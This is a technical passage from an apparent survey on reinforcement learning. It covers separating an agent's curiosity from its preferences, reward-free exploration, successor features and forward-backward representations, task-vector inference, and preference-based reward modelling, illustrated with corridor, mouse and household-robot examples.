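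If the guest returns to the kitchen on the ninth evening, when the library's bonus has dropped to 0.333, then $u_K - u_L$ is also at least $0.233\,\eta$. As with the bandit algorithms, the observer infers the gap from when the guest switches, but only as a multiple of $\eta$. This inference assumes that the guest is curious and makes no mistakes. The guest might instead have returned because they liked the library but had finished a book there, or because they had been lost and found the right corridor.

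### Why behaviour does not separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour is not enough to settle this kind of question. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. They assume the observer knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. A state can include the person's whole history, so the argument also covers people whose choices change with experience.

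A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ explain an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For every $R$, there is a planner that satisfies this by producing $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Watching an agent in more environments can reduce the usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning if the agent is optimal, but it doesn't help here because the observer doesn't know how far the agent is from optimal.

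Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out absurd ones. When Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any other.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Produces $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
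| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others | Hates everything they do |

Applying any correct explanation's planner to its reward function gives $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any row of the table. Each row is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest correct explanation. A sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length, which reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back, so simplicity can't even show whether the guest loves or hates the library.

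Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Their formal results hold for programming languages in which the constructions above are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the true explanation in one symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation.

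An observer who only wants to predict what the guest will do can use either of two theories that make the same predictions. As the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes, data can't change the relative probability of such theories. The difference between them matters to a host who wants to please the guest, because the host would buy more books under one theory and lock the library under its opposite.

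### What the observer has to add

An observer can infer more by making assumptions about the planner, as the methods for inferring rewards from a learner do. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they include a standard of reasonable behaviour, which can't be learned from observation alone. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share some such assumptions. A common assumption is that people mostly choose what is best for them but make random errors. This fails when errors are systematic. If a guest takes the same wrong corridor to the library every evening, the observer will conclude that the guest prefers the library.

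The observer must also decide whether curiosity is part of the reward or part of the planner. One guest may enjoy unfamiliar rooms, while another wants a comfortable chair and tries rooms to find one. Both could make the same choices, but a reliable guide to the chairs would remove only the second guest's reason to explore.

Evidence from inside the agent can help separate motives that produce the same behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and call because his confidence convinces her that he has the better cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call. The algorithms behind the call would differ. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it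 is above 50%, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the algorithm would know which Alice wanted, if its variables meant what their names suggest. A brain has no labelled variables, so a neuroscientist would first have to establish what each pattern of activity represents.

### When fading interest is evidence of curiosity

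If the observer assumes that the guest pursues their rewards competently, repeated visits can help distinguish curiosity from preference, because the novelty bonus shrinks with each visit while a stable liking persists. A curious guest who likes both rooms equally would begin to alternate after 99 evenings in the library, whereas one who prefers the library would stay there. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023), in the review *Curiosity-driven exploration*, report that people and animals spontaneously turn towards novel or surprising things, and that this response also weakens after a few exposures.

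However, preferences can also fade, as when a thirsty mouse drinks enough and loses interest in water. Curiosity can also persist. Forgetting makes a familiar room novel again, and an agent rewarded for surprise may keep watching random static on a television indefinitely. Some animals avoid unfamiliar objects, so they may visit an object more often as it becomes familiar, which would look like a growing preference.

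The test also fails to distinguish enjoying novelty from searching for something better. A UCB demonstrator values only extrinsic reward, but its confidence widths shrink with repeated tries much as the guest's novelty bonus does. A diner who chose restaurants this way could lose interest in new ones at nearly the same rate as a diner who enjoys novelty.

Experimenters can separate curiosity from preference by making information useless for earning rewards. In some tasks the review covers, payment is random or fixed, so participants' choices don't affect their earnings. People and monkeys still choose to see unfamiliar things, or to find out early about a reward they will receive anyway. In other experiments, participants must give something up or take a risk to get information. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which monkeys gave up juice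 to learn about future rewards and adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. Participants value the information at least as much as what they give up for it.

These experiments work only if participants understand that the information won't help them. Information is often useful in everyday life, so participants may seek it out of habit even when it is useless.

Distinguishing between kinds of curiosity, such as novelty-seeking and surprise-seeking, also takes care. The review compares two sequences of the stimuli A and B. One repeats the pattern AAAB, and the other is random, with A appearing 75% of the time. B is rarer, and therefore more novel, in both. Once someone has learned the pattern, B is not surprising in the repeating sequence, but in the random one it carries 2 bits of surprise, compared with 0.42 for A. Because B is both more novel and more surprising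 in the random sequence, an experiment that used only that sequence could not tell the two kinds of curiosity apart.

This may help explain why different experiments have identified novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment as the main drive of human curiosity. Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards and found that the best-performing reward depended heavily on the environment. They propose generating environments in which the six rewards produce behaviour as different as possible, so that an experiment can distinguish them. The participants' goal probably matters too. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study of people searching for a rewarding image, found that novelty-seeking explained their choices best. It suggests, however, that people asked to draw an accurate map might seek uncertainty instead.

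### Mice in a labyrinth

Two research groups have tried to infer such motives from the same recordings of mice. In the recordings, two cohorts of ten mice explored a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. The experimenters had restricted one cohort's access to water and given it a water port at the end of one path. The other cohort was not thirsty and had no port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe a mouse's reward as a weighted sum of maps. Each map assigns a fixed value to every location, and the weights change during a trip into the labyrinth:

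$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s).$$

They assumed that mice usually choose the better actions but sometimes err. They fitted the maps and weights to 80% of about 200 similar trips per cohort. For the thirsty mice, they found a "water" map that mattered early in a trip and a "home" map that became dominant after about six seconds. For the other mice, they found a "home" map and an "explore" map, in which home had low value, a spot near it had high value and many other places had some value. The model predicted the remaining trips much better than models with a constant reward.

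The "explore" map is weak evidence of curiosity. It gives each place a value that doesn't depend on how often the mouse has been there, so it could equally describe a preference for being away from home. The analysis also kept only similar trips, which excluded roughly the first 25 trips for each mouse, when the labyrinth was least familiar. The weights change over the course of a trip, but in the same way on every trip, so the model couldn't show whether the mice lost interest over the night.

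*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWIRL, which models an animal as switching between hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The reward can depend on the mouse's previous location as well as its current one, and the chance of switching modes depends on where the mouse is. A model with three modes (water, home and explore) best fitted 238 trajectories of 500 steps each from the thirsty cohort.

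Ashwood and colleagues had found no "explore" map for these mice, but they had analysed much shorter trips, of about 20 steps, selected for their similarity. Whether thirsty mice seem to explore for its own sake therefore depends on which stretches of behaviour researchers analyse and which model they use.

Some of what Ke and colleagues label exploration may be a response to the limited water supply. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a good reason to leave. In explore mode, the inferred reward was 1.0 for leaving the port and 0.4 for staying. Ke and colleagues also assume in SWIRL that the mice act optimally for their internal rewards, because the mice had learned direct routes to the water within the first hour. SWIRL's memory of two locations is too short to record how often a mouse has visited a place. Versions with a memory of three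 or four locations predicted the trajectories better, which suggests that a longer history matters.

Both methods located the water from behaviour alone, and because the experimenters knew where it was, this is an independent check on the water motive. Neither study has a similar check on the explore motive in the labyrinth. In a different experiment, with mice in an empty arena, Ke and colleagues compared inferred rewards with dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward signals. They analysed 159 sequences of behaviours such as sniffing and grooming and found five modes. In two of these, the inferred rewards correlated with dopamine fluctuations at 0.40 and 0.48. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same recordings and obtained a correlation of about 0.3.

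These correlations suggest that the inferred rewards reflect something in the brain, but they account for less than a quarter of the variation. They also don't distinguish curiosity from preference, because dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli as well as to rewards, and may help start movements.

### People who keep looking

The most informative of these studies, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), varied the payoff directly. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking on one of three discs. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach any goal five times. They could also enter a region of 50 images that led to one another at random, but they did not know that it contained no goals.

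In practice, each participant could reach only one goal, and the researchers randomly assigned its value. Participants who found the 2-franc goal had reason to keep looking for a better one, while those who found the 4-franc goal had none. The analysis included 57 people: 21 in the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group.

Participants with less valuable goals searched longer and spent more of their time in the random region. The 2-franc group's searches showed no sign of getting shorter over the last four rounds. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region, though they had nothing to gain. Most of them were probably not lost, because all three groups did much better than chance when asked to draw the network afterwards. Thirty of the 57 participants drew the whole path to the final choice before the goal.

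The researchers then fitted four models that differed only in their intrinsic reward: novelty, information gain, surprise or none. They tested each model on participants left out of the fitting. Novelty best explained most participants' choices, with information gain second, and the ranking was the same in every group. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, against 33% by chance. When the researchers simulated 60 participants with each model, the comparison always identified the model that had generated the data.

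Interest in the region did not fade, which counted in favour of novelty as the explanation. An ideal seeker of information gain would work out that the region is random and lose interest, but novelty lasts longer because there are so many images. After 100 visits, a person has seen each image about twice on average, and a count bonus like the guest's would still be at 58% of its initial value. An observer who expected curiosity to fade within five rounds would have mistaken this behaviour for a stable liking for the region.

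Random assignment makes the effect of the payoff convincing. The evidence that novelty was the other motive is less direct. It comes from comparing four models, without brain recordings or a separate measure of motives to confirm it. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their model, which has about 30 parameters, as a summary of the data and don't claim it reflects how people think.

They also excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of actions after the first round, treating this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, where long searches could not pay off. Those three may have been inattentive or the most curious people in the experiment.

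## Specifying the goal after exploration has finished

Inferring a goal from an agent's behaviour is hard when the agent may also be acting out of curiosity. Labelling avoids this problem because someone states the goal after the agent has explored, so nobody has to infer it. In the five-cell corridor, the same hour of exploration could serve a designer who wants the agent in cell 5 or one who wants it in cell 3.

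### A guarantee for every reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a precise problem. The environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, every episode lasts $H$ steps, and the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1. In the exploration phase, the agent plays $K$ episodes and records its states and actions but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. Someone now gives it a reward function $r$, and it has to compute a policy $\hat\pi$ from the recorded data that satisfies

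$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_1; r) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1; r)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

With high probability, this must hold for every $r$ at once, including one that an adversary picks after seeing the data. The sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of episodes $K$ it needs.

Their algorithm works as follows.

1. For each state $s$ and step $h$, the agent receives a temporary reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 otherwise. A standard learning algorithm trains on this reward, so the agent learns to reach $s$ as reliably as it can.
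2. The agent keeps the policies from all these runs but changes each one to act at random once it reaches its target, so that it tries every action there.
3. It plays many more episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from this collection, and records what happens.
4. It estimates the dynamics by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.
5. When someone supplies $r$, a planning method computes the best policy for the estimated dynamics.

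The temporary rewards in step 1 are intrinsic, since they don't depend on any task.

Some states may be almost impossible to reach, so no algorithm can collect much data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at step $h$ if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$. The agent can ignore all other states. Any policy reaches each of them with probability below $\delta$ and collects at most $H$ in reward from then on, so over $S$ states and $H$ steps they contribute at most $S \cdot H \cdot \delta \cdot H = \varepsilon/2$ to the policy's expected reward.

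The number of episodes is at most a constant times

$$\frac{H^5S^2A\,\iota}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^7S^4A\,\iota^3}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. Jin and colleagues also proved that every reward-free algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. An agent that has the reward from the start needs only about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$, so preparing for every reward multiplies the cost by roughly the number of states. The reason is that an agent with a known reward only has to learn how good the next state will be on average. An agent that has to be ready for any reward must learn the probability of each possible next state, because a later reward could depend on any of them.

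*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) raised the lower bound on the amount of reward-free exploration needed to the order of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ for environments whose dynamics can change from step to step. An algorithm from 2021 already achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors, so the question of how much exploration small environments need is essentially settled. The extra factor of $S$ disappears if the reward comes from a fixed and fairly small class of candidates. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires this class to be chosen without looking at the exploration data. The first bound for this case grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles it.

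In the corridor, with ten-step episodes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ gives 5 million episodes if we ignore constants and logarithms, or 1 million for a small class of rewards. This is far more than the corridor needs. Each action in a given cell always has the same outcome, so ten transitions, one for each action in each cell, reveal the whole layout. The bounds are so high because they cover the worst case, in which an action may lead to any state with nearly equal probability.

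Novelty bonuses can also provide this kind of coverage, but they require more samples. Jin and colleagues analysed an agent that receives a reward of 1 in states it has seldom visited and 0 elsewhere. This agent can eventually prepare for any reward, but Ridel and Cohen estimate that it needs on the order of $H^{11}S^2A/\varepsilon^3$ samples. For an agent that tries to spread its visits as evenly as possible, the number of samples grows with $S^5$ in the best available analysis.

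The guarantee requires finitely many states and actions, and the dynamics must be the same when the agent explores and when it pursues the goal. The reward may depend only on the current state, action and step. A reward for visiting cell 3 before cell 5 doesn't qualify unless the state records whether the agent has been in cell 3. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach to environments with too many states to list, provided that their dynamics are linear in known features. Its agent also explores with an intrinsic reward, which the algorithm recalculates before every episode.

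### Evidence from simulated robots and games

The evidence for robots with continuous movements, or agents that see images, comes mainly from benchmarks. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, in which an agent first trains on intrinsic rewards and then adapts to a task with an extrinsic reward. It tested eight methods on twelve control tasks, and none solved the benchmark. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal results, but noted that the environment is almost identical in the two phases. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent adapts to a new goal in a familiar environment.

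Agents in this benchmark still interact with the environment after they receive the reward. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) removed that step. Its procedure, ExORL, stores the transitions from reward-free exploration, calculates the new task's reward for each one, and trains a policy on the labelled data alone. Learning from a fixed dataset usually requires special algorithms, because data from an agent that pursued one task leave out many actions, and a learner can overestimate the value of actions it has never seen. With the more varied data from exploration, ordinary algorithms matched or beat the special ones.

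In the broadest recent comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards with agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The agents can practise in imagined episodes without acting in the environment. While an agent explores, the simulator also provides task rewards, but only a separate part of the agent learns from them. That part learns to predict the rewards and to maximise them in imagination, and it doesn't affect the world model or the exploration. Keller and colleagues call the result zero-shot because the agent has collected no data for the purpose of the task, although it has received many reward labels.

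The results depended heavily on the environment. On 25 control tasks in which simulated robots sense their own joints, a million steps of exploration with many of the intrinsic rewards led to scores as good as those of agents trained directly on the task. In Craftax Classic, a faster version of the game Crafter, the best intrinsic reward led to only 51% of the directly trained agent's score after five million steps, and many rewards based on entropy or skills gave no benefit. Many goals in this game have prerequisites, such as making a tool before mining a material, so an exploring agent may never reach them.

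In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm that had explored with random network distillation opened the microwave in every test, but none of the 24 intrinsic rewards prepared the arm to open the hinged cabinet.

Keller and colleagues then let the agents practise on the task, after resetting everything except the world model and the stored data. The best agent in Craftax had explored with Never Give Up, a reward that multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up, although this estimate combines scores from two slightly different tests.

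The comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those included, the curious agent took 5.5 million steps to reach a score that direct training reached in 3.1 million. Exploring first saves effort only if several tasks share the same exploration, or if steps with a reward are much harder to obtain than steps without one.

### Successor features

ExORL has to train a new policy for every new reward. With suitable preparation, an agent can skip most of this work. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a policy will encounter from how much anyone values it. Suppose that a list of $d$ features $\phi(s)$ describes each state and that the reward for entering a state is a weighted sum of them, $r(s) = z \cdot \phi(s)$. The successor features of a policy are the discounted sum of the features it can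 expect to encounter:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\right].$$

The weights $z$ are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum, and the expected return is

$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = z \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a).$$

The agent can learn $\psi$ without any reward. Once it has the weights, a single multiplication tells it how good the policy is.

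In the corridor, suppose the first feature is 1 on entering cell 3 and the second is 1 on entering cell 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that walks straight from cell 1 to cell 5 has successor features $(0.9,\ 0.729)$, and a policy that paces between cells 2 and 3 has $(4.74,\ 0)$. The agent can use these to compare the two policies under each of three goals without taking another step. If someone values only cell 5, the weights are $(0, 1)$ and walking has the higher value, 0.729 to 0. If they value only cell 3, pacing has the higher value, 4.74 to 0.9. If cell 3 is worth 1 and cell 5 is worth 10, walking has the higher value again, 8.19 to 4.74.

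Barreto and colleagues also combine stored policies. In each state, the agent calculates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the successor features are accurate, the combined policy is at least as good as each of the stored ones. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) shows that some guarantees still hold when the new reward is not a weighted sum of the features, and that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as features.

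A behavioural foundation model takes this further by training a policy $\pi_z$ for every possible list of weights. During training, an algorithm draws many lists $z$ at random and improves each policy for the corresponding reward, so that

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a\; z \cdot \psi^{\pi_z}(s,a).$$

A user then chooses a task by choosing $z$, the task vector.

### Learning the features as well

Successor features require someone to choose $\phi$. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced forward-backward representations, a way to learn the features and the policies together from transitions without rewards. The method starts from the successor measure $M^\pi$, a table of how much discounted time a policy will spend at each state-action pair, given where it starts. If the reward is a vector $r$ with one entry per pair, then $Q^\pi_r = M^\pi r$.

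Suppose that, for every policy in the family, the large table is the product of two smaller ones, $M^{\pi_z} = F_z^\top B$. The forward table $F_z$ summarises where the policy leads from each starting point, and the backward table $B$ summarises how an agent can get to each destination.

1. For any $z$, the value of $\pi_z$ under the reward $r$ is $F_z^\top B r$.
2. Set $z_r = Br$. The value of $\pi_{z_r}$ is then $F_{z_r}^\top z_r$.
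3. Define every policy in the family by $\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$. The policy $\pi_{z_r}$ then always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, which is the condition for an optimal policy.

In a large environment, networks replace the tables and an average over the training data replaces the product $Br$:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\big].$$

If the goal is to reach a single known state and action, the user can simply set $z$ to the value of $B$ there.

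Touati and Ollivier's proof covers every bounded reward, provided that training is perfect and $z$ has enough dimensions. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. Ten are enough for the corridor, but a robot with continuous joint angles would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions than required, the predicted values are always arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier had acknowledged that this happens because the model treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. They used about 100 dimensions for navigation tasks, where the main effect was to blur rewards over nearby places.

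If designers know which aspects of the environment future goals will concern, they can train $B$ on those aspects alone. This makes learning easier because the designers have already supplied some information about the goal. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier used only the player's position, so the model could handle any reward that depended on position.

Zheng and colleagues also found that training may fail to converge, because the policies depend on $F$ and $F$ must describe those policies. Their alternative learns a representation for one fixed policy, the one that collected the data. For a given reward, the agent takes the action that would be best if the fixed policy took over afterwards. This is enough in the corridor, where a step to the right improves even a random walker's chance of reaching cell 5. The method generally yields only one round of improvement, but it raised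 average zero-shot performance by 24% across ten simulated domains, evidently because the networks could learn its simpler target more accurately than the ideal one.

### From labels to a task vector

After this training, the model has a policy for every task vector but no basis for choosing among them. Exploration has provided coverage of the environment and features for describing rewards, but the goal has to come from the labels.

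The labels may come from a program, from a person who scores individual states or, less directly, from people's comparisons of behaviours. Given rewards for a sample of states, the usual method is to choose the weights with the smallest squared error:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \mathbb{E}\big[(r(s) - z \cdot \phi(s))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s)\,r(s)\big].$$

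For forward-backward representations, the average $\mathbb{E}[rB]$ is the same solution for a rescaled version of $B$.

Suppose a household robot has two features. The first is 1 when the robot is at the table, and the second is 1 when it is holding a cup. A person labels three states: at the table without the cup, $(1,0)$; elsewhere with the cup, $(0,1)$; and at the table with the cup, $(1,1)$. If the person wants the robot to hold the cup, the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. Summing over the three states gives

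$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

so $z = (0, 1)$, which reproduces all three labels exactly. Two of the labels would have been enough, because there are only two weights to find.

If the person wants the cup at the table, the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The right-hand side becomes $(1, 1)$ and the solution is $z = (1/3,\ 1/3)$. The fitted rewards are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so each differs from its label by 1/3. More labels of the same three kinds can't improve the fit much, because the goal is outside the span of the features, meaning that no weighted sum of "at the table" and "holding the cup" equals "both at once".

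The fit still ranks the three states correctly, but the robot may do the wrong thing. Suppose it is at the table, the cup is five steps away, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the robot stays where it is, it collects a fitted reward of 1/3 per step, worth 3.33. If it fetches the cup, it collects nothing for five steps, 1/3 per step on the way back, and 2/3 per step after that, worth 3.13. The robot therefore stays at the table without the cup, even though by the person's actual standard staying is worth 0 and fetching is worth 3.49.

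### When least squares chooses the wrong behaviour

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, argue that squared error is the wrong measure of success for a task vector. It weights every labelled state equally, so thousands of unimportant states can outweigh the few that matter. Suppose the only feature is −1 in 99 states, each with a reward of 0.1, and +1 in one state with a reward of 1. The least-squares weight is $(1 - 9.9)/100 = -0.089$. The fitted reward is then negative in the best state and positive in all the others, so the agent avoids the best state. Adding a constant feature would solve this case, but designers rarely know in advance which features a learned representation lacks.

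Tu and colleagues derive a bound on how much reward this costs. Let $\hat r$ be the fitted reward, $\Delta r$ its error, and $\Delta M$ the difference between the discounted visits of the policies that are optimal for $\hat r$ and for $r$. The value lost is then

$$V_r^{\pi_r} - V_r^{\pi_{\hat r}} \;\le\; \lVert \Delta M \rVert_1 \cdot \lVert \Delta r \rVert_\infty.$$

The chosen policy scores at least as high under $\hat r$ as the truly optimal policy, so any loss must come from errors in $\hat r$ at states the two policies visit to different extents. For the robot, the largest error is 1/3. Staying and fetching have no states in common, so their discounted visits differ by 20. The bound on the loss is therefore 6.67, and the actual loss is 3.49.

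Either factor can make the loss zero. The fitted reward may be exact, which is the aim of least squares, or it may be wrong in a way that still leads the agent to the right places. For example, the weights $(0.1,\ 0.9)$ fit the robot's labels badly, with a total squared error of 0.82 compared with 0.33 for least squares, but they make the robot fetch the cup and bring it back to the table, as the person wanted.

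Nobody knows the optimal policy's visits in advance, so Tu and colleagues use a substitute. Their method, BLS, divides the labelled states into a high-reward set $G$ and a low-reward set $N$. It starts from the least-squares solution and adjusts $z$ to reduce

$$\log \sum_{s \in G} e^{-z\cdot\phi(s)} + \log \sum_{s \in N} e^{z\cdot\phi(s)} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z\cdot\phi(s) - \hat z\cdot\phi(s))^2\big].$$

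The first term raises the lowest fitted rewards in $G$, the second lowers the highest ones in $N$, and the third keeps the result close to the least-squares solution. The adjustment takes 500 steps and about a second on a graphics card.

On OGBench, a benchmark of mazes and manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, BLS raised the average success rate over five kinds of features from 28.7% to 35.1%. Two earlier methods, which adjust the task vector during 20 further episodes with rewards, reached 20.8% and 27.7%. With denser rewards, BLS improved the average results on 18 of 20 control tasks and on 42 of 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid.

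In one maze, Tu and colleagues trained models with different numbers of features and inferred the task from the same number of labels each time.

| Number of features | Success with least squares (%) | Success with BLS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.9 | 84.7 |
| 50 | 74.3 | 87.7 |
| 100 | 59.2 | 87.5 |
| 200 | 25.3 | 82.1 |
| 500 | 9.2 | 79.6 |
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 82.7 |

The theory of forward-backward representations suggests using more dimensions so that fewer rewards fall outside the span. The models in the table used a different kind of learned feature, but their results show that extra dimensions can make task inference much worse if the method for choosing $z$ stays the same.

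BLS helps, but it has clear limits. It made some tasks worse, and the success rate for moving two cubes rose only from 2.2% to 7.3%. Sparse rewards need a small $\lambda$ and dense rewards a large one, so the user has to know something about the reward's shape. Tu and colleagues describe the link between ranking rewards correctly and visiting the right states as an empirical observation, without a guarantee. That link fails for the robot with the cup, because the two features play symmetrical roles in the three labels, so BLS would keep their weights equal and the robot would stay at the table.

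The form of the label also affects the success rate. Tu and colleagues tested two ways of setting the task vector for 50 humanoid target poses. Fitting it to a proximity reward by least squares succeeded 14.4% of the time, while using the target's backward representation directly succeeded 50.0% of the time. BLS raised the direct method's rate only slightly, to 51.6%. A user who can specify the exact state they want is probably better off using its backward representation than converting the state into thousands of reward labels.

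### Choosing behaviour to identify the reward

These methods assume that someone can label thousands of stored states. This is easy in a simulator but may take a lot of work if a person has to judge each image, and a model's owner may not share its training data. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) instead let the agent find its task vector by acting and observing rewards. Their method, OpTI-BFM, chooses policies much as the UCB algorithm chooses arms in a bandit problem.

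The agent keeps a least-squares estimate $\hat z$ of the task vector and a matrix $V = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top$, which records how thoroughly it has sampled each combination of features. At every step, it chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\psi(s,z)\cdot\hat z + \beta\sqrt{\psi(s,z)^\top V^{-1}\psi(s,z)}.$$

The first term is the return the agent expects from policy $\pi_z$, given the rewards so far. The second is large if the policy leads to features whose rewards the agent has rarely observed. The agent takes one action, observes the reward, updates $\hat z$ and $V$, and chooses again. It now explores to learn the reward function, which is possible only because the environment has started to supply rewards.

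Rupf and colleagues proved that the regret over $n$ episodes grows no faster than $d\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per episode therefore roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The proof assumes that the successor features are perfect, that the reward is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and that the agent can find the exact maximum. It also covers only a slower version of the method that changes policy once per episode.

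OpTI-BFM was tested on three simulated robots, with four tasks each, using a forward-backward model. Within five episodes, or about 5,000 labelled steps, the agent performed as well as one whose task vector came from 50,000 labelled samples. Task vectors were also fitted to data from a curious agent trained with random network distillation, which identified the tasks better than data from randomly chosen policies in the model, but OpTI-BFM tended to need fewer steps than either. An agent that tracks its uncertainty about the rewards can skip unfamiliar places that would not reduce that uncertainty.

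The agent's uncertainty is reliable only if the features can express the goal. Suppose the household robot has spent 100 steps at the table without the cup and 100 steps elsewhere with it, and has received no reward. It estimates both weights as 0. The width for "both at once" is proportional to $\sqrt{1/100 + 1/100} \approx 0.14$, compared with 0.1 for each of the two states it has visited. The robot is therefore nearly as certain about holding the cup at the table as about the states it has tried, and it predicts a reward of 0 there. If it then stops exploring, it will never discover the one state the person wanted. Rupf and colleagues found that their method worked well even when its assumptions did not hold exactly, but they tested it on standard tasks that forward-backward models already handle well when they have enough labels.

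## Asking people to judge exploratory behaviour

Few people could say whether a robot's posture deserves a reward of 0.3 or 0.6, but most could watch two short clips of the robot and say which they prefer. *PrefO2O* (2026) notes that comparisons are also often easier to provide than demonstrations, because a demonstrator has to get every action right. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a program fits a reward function to such comparisons, and an agent trains on that function.

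### From comparisons to a reward function

A clip, or segment, $\sigma$ is a short run of consecutive states and actions. A neural network $\hat r$, the reward model, assigns a reward to each step. The usual link between these rewards and a person's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 0 as

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}.$$

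Training adjusts the network to maximise the predicted probability of the person's answers, by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

Suppose the network's rewards add up to 2.0 over one four-step clip and 0.5 over another. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$. If they choose the first clip, the loss is 0.20. If they choose the second, the loss is 1.70, and training lowers the rewards along the first clip and raises them along the second. Each answer compares whole clips, so the network needs many comparisons to learn which steps account for the person's preferences.

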